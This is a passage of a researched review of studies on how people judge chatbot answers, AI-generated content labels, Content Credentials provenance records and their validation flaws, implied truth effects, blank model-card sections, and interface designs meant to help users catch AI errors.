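Explanations did sometimes reveal the AI's mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. This fits what Park and colleagues found about contradictions, but it rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. The explanations were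 also under 180 words, and the same contradiction would be much harder to find in a trace several pages long.

### How often people question an answer

To see what happens outside experiments, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In about 369,000 of them, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it.

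Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7 percent of those replies. Some asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), and others disputed the answer or offered a correction. In the other 71.3 percent, they carried on without visibly checking the answer.

This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that people check. The records don't show whether users clicked a link or looked something up elsewhere, so they miss anyone who checked an answer, was satisfied and didn't mention it. They also leave out people who read an answer and never replied, many of whom may have checked nothing. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed. Users also chose to share these conversations, so the sample may not be typical.

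The figure also doesn't show whether the answers users questioned were wrong, because Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the chatbots' claims were true. A user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a mistake.

Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the model in more than 70 percent of their replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14 percent) than when they wanted help with writing (5 percent). This is probably because someone whose computer still doesn't work after following the instructions knows immediately that something is wrong.

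The saved answers rarely included links that users could open to check a claim. Software marked about 32 percent of the answers as invoking research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. In a small check, about a third of the marked answers did not invoke an authority, which would lower the first figure to about 21 percent. The 1.3 percent figure may be too low, because the collections didn't always preserve links that users had seen on screen. The conversations also ended in 2025, and chatbots may provide links more often now.

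Even so, whether these answers mentioned an authority was almost unrelated to whether they linked to one. A phrase such as "according to official figures" may make the answer about Brazil sound well sourced, but readers have to ask which figures before they can check anything.

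## Labels that say where content came from

A provenance label describes only the content's history, unlike a link beside a chatbot's answer, which can lead readers to evidence for a claim. Readers have to work out whether that history matters to the claim. They often confuse four possibilities: that AI produced the content, that someone edited it, that it is misleading, and that its message is false.

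Suppose four posts about flooding in the same town appear in someone's feed.

| Post | Made with AI? | Edited? | Misleading? | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's photo of the only flooded street, with the caption "Flooding in town today" | No | No | Yes, if people think the whole town is under water | No |
| A photo from 2019 with the same caption, posted on a dry day | No | No | Yes | Yes |
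| An AI picture of a flood, with a true caption about a closed bridge | Yes | No | Only if people take it for a photo of the scene | No |
| Today's photo, from which a phone's AI tool has removed a litter bin | Partly | Yes | No | No |

An "AI-generated" label belongs on the picture with the bridge caption and perhaps on the photo with the missing bin. The only post with a false claim is the old photo, which was made without AI.

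Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, recommend judging each piece of evidence by the claim it can support. They separate a picture's origin from its factual truth, and both from whether the people in it agreed to its use. They say that whether a picture counts as synthetic also depends on what the viewer wants to know. For example, editing a bin out of a photo of a street matters to a judge in a photography competition but not to someone checking whether the street flooded.

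### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials, the C2PA standard, attach a signed record to a file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and adds the hash to the record.
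3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to the signer.
4. Someone who receives the file opens it in a validator, which may be a website or part of a social media platform. The validator checks the signature, looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the file with the hash.

If the file passes, a reader may conclude that the record comes from that signer and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since it was signed. The record's accuracy depends on the signer, because a file can pass even if its record is false.

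A valid and accurate record can show that a caption is false. If the camera that took the 2019 flood photo had signed it, anyone who checked the record could see the date. But a record couldn't correct the impression left by today's photo of the one flooded street, because the camera, date and place are all genuine. It also wouldn't reveal that an accident was staged, since the camera would sign that photo too.

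Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip the record from a file. Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran focus groups before their experiment on image labels, and some participants were surprised by how little technical skill it takes to remove a record.

An invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels, can point to a stored copy of the record. But if someone has altered the picture, it will no longer match the hash in that copy, and the watermark alone can't show what changed. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and databases of similar images, and only 20 gave high confidence in a file's history. They expect most files to return no result until many more products use the standard.

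### When "valid" is the wrong answer

A reader also depends on the validator to check correctly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specification and products built on it, and found several ways to make a validator give wrong or contradictory results.

Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still labelled the signature valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, labelled it invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The specification makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since looking up a certificate can reveal what someone is viewing.

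Privacy also explains a second weakness. The standard lets a device leave some parts of a file unprotected so that people can later remove details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed it in one photo, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They also replaced the timestamp that is supposed to show when someone signed a file.

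Genuine records can fail validation too. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because certificates expire. Nobody had altered the file, so a reader who took the failure as a sign of forgery would be wrong.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the standard doesn't achieve the security it promises and isn't ready for journalism or legal evidence. Their examples show that forgery is possible, but not how often it happens. They object to how the specification uses the underlying cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, and version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions.

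Microsoft helped found C2PA, and its report is more hopeful. Young and colleagues think high confidence is possible when a secure data centre creates and signs the file, as it can for an AI image, but not when the file comes from a conventional offline camera without special security hardware. This is a problem for news, where the camera's record is usually the most valuable.

### Accurate labels that mislead

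Even a correct record can mislead people when a platform shortens it to a few words. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, someone takes a genuine photo, uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail, and shares the result. The tool correctly records that it modified part of the image. If a platform then displays only "AI-generated or modified", people may dismiss a real event as fake. Anyone who wants to discredit a photo could make such an edit deliberately.

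Young and colleagues suggest displaying a small copy of the original and marking the edited region. A viewer could then see, for example, that the change affected a patch of sky and not the crowd below it. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it on viewers, who would still have to open the record and compare the two pictures.

Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that the company had wrongly applied the original to their images. The newer wording is less likely to misrepresent a photographer's work, but it also gives readers less information.

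More detail may not prevent confusion either. A 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, tested displays like C2PA's, which can show a picture's edit history. Participants confused the credibility of the picture with that of the information about its origin. A reader who sees a trustworthy record of a picture's origin may therefore trust the post as well.

### What the wording suggests

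A label's wording affects which of the four claims people think it makes. In 2023 Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly connected "AI generated" with content made by AI, but thought "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant content intended to mislead. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports an experiment in which labelling some AI images slightly raised belief in unlabelled ones. They chose the label "AI-generated" because Epstein and colleagues had found it fairly neutral in the United States, Mexico and Brazil.

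A neutral label such as "AI-generated" can reduce belief in a post's claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw a post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". The "manipulated" and "false" labels also reduced people's stated willingness to share the post, but the "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on it.

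Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief looked like an improvement. True claims are also needed to test whether labels make people doubt accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with true and false headlines, involving 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants judged labelled headlines to be less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them.

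According to Altay and Gilardi, participants believed labeled content less because they assumed AI had produced the whole article without human involvement. The participants didn't think that "AI-generated" meant "false". So people can know what a label means and still draw an unwarranted conclusion from it. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a similar study by Li and Yang in which labels on text had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

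### True and false claims with real and AI images

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their experiment to find out whether labels improve people's judgment of claims or merely make them doubt whatever has a label. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU. There were six posts of each type:

- false claims with AI images, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham
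- true claims with AI images, such as Lady Gaga appearing in the series *Wednesday*
- false claims with real photos, such as the sighting of an unknown species in Chernobyl
- true claims with real photos, such as an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington

One group saw no labels. A second group saw a small "AI-Generated" label in the corner of every AI image. The third group saw the same posts with a third of the labelling wrong, so some AI images had no label and some real photos had one. Participants said whether they thought each claim was true and how confident they were.

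The researchers considered three ways labels might work. They might remind people to think about truth, which would improve judgments of all the posts. They might make people examine labelled posts more carefully, which would improve judgments of those posts, true and false alike. Or people might treat a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of a label as a sign that it was true.

The table shows roughly how often an average participant would judge an average post correctly. The figures were calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model. The published coefficients are rounded, so each figure could be off by a point or two.

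| Type of post | No labels | Correct labels | A third of labelling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, real photo | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| True claim, real photo | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images but also led them to reject more of the true ones. The labels also made false claims with real photos more believable. These three differences were significant in a comparison between the group without labels and the two labelled groups combined, but the small improvement for true claims with real photos was not.

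This pattern fits the idea that people used the label to judge whether a claim was true. If labels had prompted more careful thought, people should have become better at recognising true claims with AI images, but they became worse. Further support comes from the group with faulty labels, where people believed more of the claims, both true and false, that went with AI images missing their labels.

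Labels mostly moved mistakes from one type of post to another, but they also made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity (d') was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the labelled groups, a very small difference (0.05 standard deviations) that was only just significant (p = 0.046). Given how readily participants answered "false", those values correspond to about 58 and 57 correct judgments out of 100.

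In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Koltermann (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff as suggesting that labels make people more cautious. The experiment supports this only for posts that had a label. All the groups tended to call claims false, so even the group without labels rejected more than half of the true ones. Labels didn't detectably change this overall tendency, because with labels people doubted AI images more and real photos less. Labels also had no detectable effect on confidence.

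The design may have encouraged people to use labels as clues to whether a post was false. The instructions described the task as identifying posts with false claims, and the labels were the most obvious difference between posts. The researchers also couldn't find enough true posts with realistic AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Some of the rewritten posts may have looked odd.

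It may also have been reasonable for participants to doubt claims shown with labelled AI images. In the experiment, half of the AI images went with true claims, so a label gave no information about truth. But in ordinary news, few organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images. If nine in ten posts with such images were false, someone who disbelieved all of them would be right nine times out of ten. This defence would weaken if honest publishers began using more AI images, and it doesn't justify being less careful with real photos.

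### Believing the label but not changing your mind

People can fully believe a label on a written argument and still respond to the argument as they would have without it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as importing drugs or paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

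Of the people who were told who wrote the message, 92.0 percent believed it. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed it by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8, so the label could have reduced the messages' effect by at most about a fifth. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate the message seemed or whether people intended to share it.

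This doesn't mean the label failed. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so participants had no false claims to reject. A sound argument for importing drugs is equally sound whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a picture of a mob outside a hospital is evidence of a mob only if a camera recorded one. That may be why labels affected belief in the image experiments but not here.

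The word "expert" may also have offset any distrust of AI. The data come from 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since. Older participants did respond less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 participants rated the credibility of eight science posts that ChatGPT had written in the style of the social media site Weibo. Half the posts were accurate and half were based on debunked rumours. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice that a detector had identified them as AI-generated. The notice lowered credibility ratings by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for accurate posts and raised them by about 0.7 for false ones. With the notice, people found false posts about as credible as accurate ones.

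The researchers suggest that Chinese readers associate AI with objectivity, which would make a dubious claim sound more factual. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't easily explain why accurate posts lost credibility. The false posts selected through early testing were also ones that people found unconvincing, so their ratings had plenty of room to rise. The study used only eight posts, so the result needs replication, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI label always makes people more sceptical.

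### A label under a news photograph

Labels in ordinary use are less prominent than the instructions in an experiment. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation, with either the original agency photo or a closely matched AI image. Some participants also saw a caption beneath the image, which either credited the photographer or read "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards answered whether the image was AI-generated.

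| What people saw | Thought the image was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photo with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the people who were shown the AI label later said that the image wasn't AI-generated. They had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they probably read the article and either missed the caption or forgot it. But in the policy experiment, 94.6 percent of people in the AI group believed that an AI had written the message. This suggests that a label may have very little effect in a photo caption even if it works when researchers point it out.

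Newsletter requests didn't differ significantly between the four groups. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter than those who thought it was real, and they rated the site's quality lower. This was true even when they had seen the real photo.

Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images attract readers when they go unnoticed and put them off when recognised. Their comparison doesn't establish that unnoticed AI images attract readers, because it grouped people by whether they had identified their image correctly. Among those who were wrong, people shown the AI image thought it was real, and people shown the photo thought it was AI. Demand for the newsletter was higher among those shown the AI image, but this may be because they believed it was real. When the researchers grouped people by belief instead, the real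 and AI images did equally well.

It is also unclear whether belief caused the lower demand, because people who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect a fake. The researchers partly addressed this by using the change in belief that the randomly assigned labels produced. That analysis supports the conclusion that belief affected how people rated the site, but it was too imprecise to show whether belief affected newsletter requests.

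Some readers thought the label covered more than the image, even though it specified the image. One wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Altay and Gilardi found the same assumption of full automation with headlines. A more specific label might prevent that assumption, but specifying the image did not prevent it for these readers.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates two easily confused labelling duties. One requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce, as far as technically feasible, so that software can detect them as artificial. People may never see the mark. Content Credentials and invisible watermarks are two ways to provide it.

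Under the other duty, whoever uses the system to produce content must tell people when it is a deepfake, meaning a realistic image, audio clip or video that could pass for genuine. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rules are looser for obviously artistic or satirical work.

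Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied from August 2026. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the EU planned to publish a code of practice that summer detailing how to comply, and wasn't due to re-examine the requirements until August 2028. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses the providers and users of AI systems, although Koltermann describes the Act as requiring platforms to label AI images. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as deceptive content. Young and colleagues report that the European Commission has recommended provenance information as one way to do this during elections.

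Neither duty under Article 50 requires anyone to check whether a message is true. The owner of the 2019 flood photo has nothing to disclose, while someone who illustrates a true story with a realistic AI picture may need a label that leads readers to doubt the story. The law can still achieve its purpose of disclosing AI use, but the experiments give much less support to the idea, also in the Act, that transparency protects against disinformation.

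### Why people might want labels anyway

People who see labels generally want to keep them. In the image experiment, 75.7 percent of those in the labelled groups wanted such labels on real social media, and only 13.5 percent were against. They weren't naive about accuracy, since even in the group with perfect labelling, 67.3 percent thought they had noticed AI images without labels. (The question itself may have prompted some of these answers.)

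People have good reasons to want to know where a picture came from that have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. Focus group members wanted to distinguish artists' own work from AI pictures and to avoid comparing real life with unrealistic images. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels can also help people decide what to read or watch. Someone who prefers to support human illustrators can act on an accurate label without making any mistake about truth. For these purposes, d' is the wrong test. A better one would measure whether people notice the label, understand which part of the content it covers, and make choices they are happy with.

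Some people want labels because they misread what labels show, which makes the popularity of labels weaker evidence that they work. One focus group member liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". People also hoped that labels would protect older relatives from deception, but labels do this only for some kinds of false post.

Honest labelling may also hurt a publisher's reputation. Half of the focus group members said they would view content more negatively if it had an AI label, and readers in the British experiment thought less of a news site when they believed it used AI images. That reaction is fair if readers value content made without AI. But it gives publishers a reason to hide their use of AI, and people who intend to deceive have no reason to label anything.

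Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that a label is about AI use, not truth. They also call for research on whether teaching people about the label's side effects would prevent those effects. The explanation could be as short as "Made with AI. This label does not show whether the post is true." But a reminder may not be enough, because Altay and Gilardi's participants already knew that "AI-generated" didn't mean "false" and still rated true headlines lower when they had that label.

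## What people conclude when a label or disclosure is missing

People who are used to seeing "AI-generated" on some pictures have to decide what to make of pictures without that label. A missing label is some evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated, and that evidence is stronger when a larger share of AI-generated pictures are labeled.

### What a missing label is worth

Suppose a feed contains 100 images, of which 50 are AI-made and 50 are real photos. The platform labels 30 of the AI images (60 percent) and never labels a real photo. That leaves 70 unlabelled images, 20 of them AI-made. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is:

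(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29

Without any labels, each image would have a 50 percent chance of being real. Labelling some of the AI images raises that chance for the unlabelled ones, so people are right to trust them somewhat more. How much more depends on coverage, the share of AI images that the platform labels.

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
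|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

The main risk is that readers overestimate coverage. If the platform labels only 10 percent of AI images, readers who know this will be fooled slightly less often than they would be without labels. But readers who think coverage is 60 percent will give every unlabelled image a 71 percent chance of being real. Since 90 percent of the AI images have no label, these readers will give the average AI image a 64 percent chance of being real, compared with 50 percent without labels. For them, labels do more good than harm only if actual coverage is above 30 percent.

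What a missing label indicates also depends on who adds the labels. Most social media platforms leave this to the people who post, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Suppose 10 of the 50 AI images are meant to deceive and their posters never label them, so all 30 labels are on harmless images. Deceptive images then make up 10 of the 70 unlabelled images, or 14 percent, compared with 10 percent of the whole feed. In this example, an unlabelled image is less likely to be AI-made than the average image in the feed, but more likely to be deceptive.

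### Fact-check warnings and the implied truth effect

Researchers first studied the effect of missing labels using warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that when some false headlines have a warning, people find unlabeled headlines more believable.

In a 2017 experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw Facebook's tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Untagged headlines were rated 0.011 higher than in the group without warnings, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones. The researchers asked some of the people who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, and 21.5 percent said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

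The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to miss. The 1,568 participants saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told everyone that a fact-checking site had checked 75 percent of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and the third group saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

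| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with stamp | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps only, the proportion of unstamped false headlines that people would consider sharing rose from 29.8 percent to 36.2 percent. This was a reasonable response to what they knew. Of the 20 unstamped headlines in that group, 16 were true and four were false, whereas only half of all the headlines were true, so a missing stamp did make a headline more likely to be true.

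When true headlines could have a stamp too, a missing stamp meant only that nobody had checked the headline, and the effect disappeared. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 to 16.0 percent. But people also became less willing to share true headlines without a stamp (35.2 percent, compared with 40.9 percent when no headlines had stamps). If signed photos become common, Content Credentials could similarly lead people to doubt genuine photos that have lost their records.

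Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase overall belief in fake news, and its spread, if they covered less than a third of false headlines. The break-even point is about 32 percent in their sharing data, but about 26 percent in their accuracy ratings. Both figures assume that a missing warning has the same effect no matter how many false headlines carry warnings. The researchers acknowledge that people should read less into a missing warning if they know that fact-checkers reach few headlines.

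Whether a story has a warning can also change over time. The researchers cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to add its tag after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated without a warning alongside others that had one.

### Do AI labels have the same effect?

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for an "implied authenticity effect", the equivalent for AI labels, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photos and six with images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. A third group saw no labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

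Both labels lowered ratings of the labelled images by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but very small, at 0.057 standard deviations.

The increase was 0.024 for real photos, which was significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, and the researchers caution that the study was too small to settle whether labels mainly make people believe real photos, which would be a benefit.

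The increase of 0.019, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, also gives no sign that participants trusted unlabelled images too much. Six of the nine unlabelled images were real, so someone who knew this and had no other clues should have raised their estimate that an unlabelled image was real from 50 to 67 percent. Participants didn't know what share of the AI images was labelled and could look for flaws in the pictures, so there was no reason to expect their ratings to rise by the full 17 points. The same 2-point rise would be slightly too large in a feed with equal numbers of real and AI images where the platform labelled only 5 percent of the AI ones, because the justified increase there is 1.3 points.

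The participants were also young and good with the internet. Their average age was 31, and only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older, so the results may not apply to older people.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But in *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that earlier labels had almost no overall effect on whether people thought an unlabelled AI image was made by a human.

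Sanderson and colleagues attribute this near-zero result to two opposing influences. Labels on some images imply that the others are authentic, but they also remind people that AI images exist, which makes them more suspicious of images in general. If so, the overall effect could be positive in one study and absent in another, depending on how strong each influence is. This explanation is less certain than the near-zero result itself, because it is harder to separate two influences on the same answer than to measure their combined effect.

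The German result may not conflict with that of Sanderson and colleagues, because neither study found a significant effect on unlabelled AI images. The studies also asked different questions, one about human involvement in making the image and the other about whether the event had happened. Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings about truth, so people had more reason to treat a missing warning as a sign of accuracy.

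People may still treat a missing AI label as a sign of accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have done this with the false claims and real photos.

### When silence should be bad news

A missing label is mildly reassuring when a platform labels AI images impartially. It should have the opposite effect when a seller decides what to disclose about its own product. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of what became known as the unravelling argument. In simple form, it has five premises:

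1. Each seller knows how good its product is.
2. Disclosing this costs nothing, and a seller can't lie about it.
3. Sellers want buyers to think as highly of their products as possible.
4. Buyers know all of this and judge a silent seller by the kind of product whose seller would stay silent.
5. Sellers expect buyers to reason this way.

Suppose five companies sell skin checkers, each with a different quality score from 1 to 5. If none of them publishes its score, buyers assume that each product is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3, so they assume a 2, and the company with a 3 publishes. Buyers now assume an average of 1.5 for the silent companies, so the company with a 2 publishes too. The company with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, but buyers can infer its score from its silence. If the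 premises hold, buyers learn every score without a law that requires disclosure.

The fourth premise failed in the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). In a simple game, a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what had been withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

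Senders also predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. So they had good reason to think they would benefit from withholding information. A company that leaves a poor test result off its website may be reasoning the same way, and its customers are unlikely to get the repeated feedback that would make them more suspicious.

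The other premises are also doubtful for AI. A developer may not have tested its model on older patients, so it may have no result to hide. Testing costs money, and outsiders often can't check the published figures. Buyers may not realise that a result is missing. A company may therefore have reasons other than a bad product for not publishing a result, so buyers shouldn't always assume the worst. They have much better grounds for suspicion if they know that a regulator required a particular test and the company doesn't publish the result.

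### Blank sections in model cards

Missing information is normal in model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The table shows how many of the cards had each section filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
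|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they built a model than how well it worked or where it failed. The software identified sections by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some limits that developers described in other words.

There doesn't seem to be a more recent count on the same scale. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 percent covered evaluation metrics, about 60 percent unsuitable uses, and about 20 percent interpretability (how far people can understand how the model works). These figures don't show that cards have improved since 2022, because the sample was small and the categories were different. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found about 2.67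 million public models on the site in February 2026. Among the 66,909 they analysed, popular models had longer cards, but the researchers didn't count blank sections.

Every model has limits, so a blank limitations section can't mean that a model has none. It is also weak evidence that the developer is hiding something. Suppose half of all models have a serious fault, and developers fill in the section for 20 percent of the sound models and 15 percent of the faulty ones. Overall, 17.5 percent of cards would have the section, close to the real figure for 2022. A model with a blank section would then have a 52 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 50 percent for all models. In the unravelling argument, silence is damning because only the worst seller stays silent, but most developers on Hugging Face left the section blank.

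Whether a section is blank can also depend on the developer's software. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had automatically written about 85 percent of the environmental impact sections. A reader who took such a section as a sign of a conscientious developer would usually be crediting the developer for text that the software wrote.

The same study tested whether better cards affect a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, in about 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. The short writing time suggests that many developers could quickly fill in their cards with facts they already have, although testing a model for faults takes much longer. But we can't tell from downloads what people had concluded from the missing cards. They may have distrusted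 undocumented models or simply not known how to use them.

What lay readers infer from a blank limitations section appears to be an open question. Liang and colleagues didn't examine it, and the studies by Crisan, Bogucka, Rao and their colleagues tested how people used completed cards. Readers might think that the model has no known problems, that the developer is hiding some, or that nobody has looked for any. Many might not notice the gap, especially if the heading is missing too, because they would have to know what a card normally contains.

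An experiment could test this by showing people four versions of the same card: with limits listed, with an empty section, with no section, and with the words "We have not tested this model for limitations." If people rated the model as safer when the section was empty or missing than when they read the explicit statement, developers would have a reason to leave the section blank. The explicit statement would distinguish untested models from models that have passed a test, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines.

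## Designs that help people catch AI errors

Even with a complete model card and an accurate label, people still have to decide whether to accept each output. Designers can influence that decision by changing when advice appears, how much work checking takes, and whether people later find out if they were right. A design helps people catch errors only if it increases rejections of wrong outputs more than rejections of right ones. Otherwise, it only makes people more suspicious, which may or may not improve their decisions.

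### Rejecting more of everything

Bo and colleagues tested the reminder to verify, which had helped people with logic questions, and two other designs. One highlighted the words for which the language model's uncertainty was highest. The other showed the model's argument without its conclusion, so people had to work out which option it supported. The table shows what people did when the advice contradicted their first answer. The values of d' (how well people told right advice from wrong) and c (how strongly they tended to reject advice) are calculated from the two rates.

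| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| Advice with reminder | 71% | 56% | 0.7 | -0.2 |
| Advice with highlights | 52% | 62% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Advice without its conclusion | 58% | 63% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

People who saw highlights rejected wrong advice more often, by 18 percentage points, but also followed right advice less often, by 14 points. The 14-point drop could be due to chance, and so could the small improvement in the study's main measure of appropriate reliance. Highlighting seems mostly to have made people more reluctant to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

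The pattern was clearer when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Those who didn't see the advice's conclusion had to finish a calculation themselves. They resisted unhelpful advice 43 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people who saw the full advice. But they also moved towards helpful advice less often, 67 percent of the time compared with 91 percent. The extra work didn't make people any better at telling good advice from bad, since both pairs of rates give a d' of about 0.3. It nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate.

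Whether such caution pays depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a design makes people reject x percentage points more of the wrong answers and y points more of the right ones, and the AI is right a share p of the time. On yes-or-no questions, people then make more correct decisions only if:

(1 - p) × x > p × y

With the figures for highlighting (18 and 14), p has to be below about 56 percent. The real cutoff is lower because the logic questions had five options, so people who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

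### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that people think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

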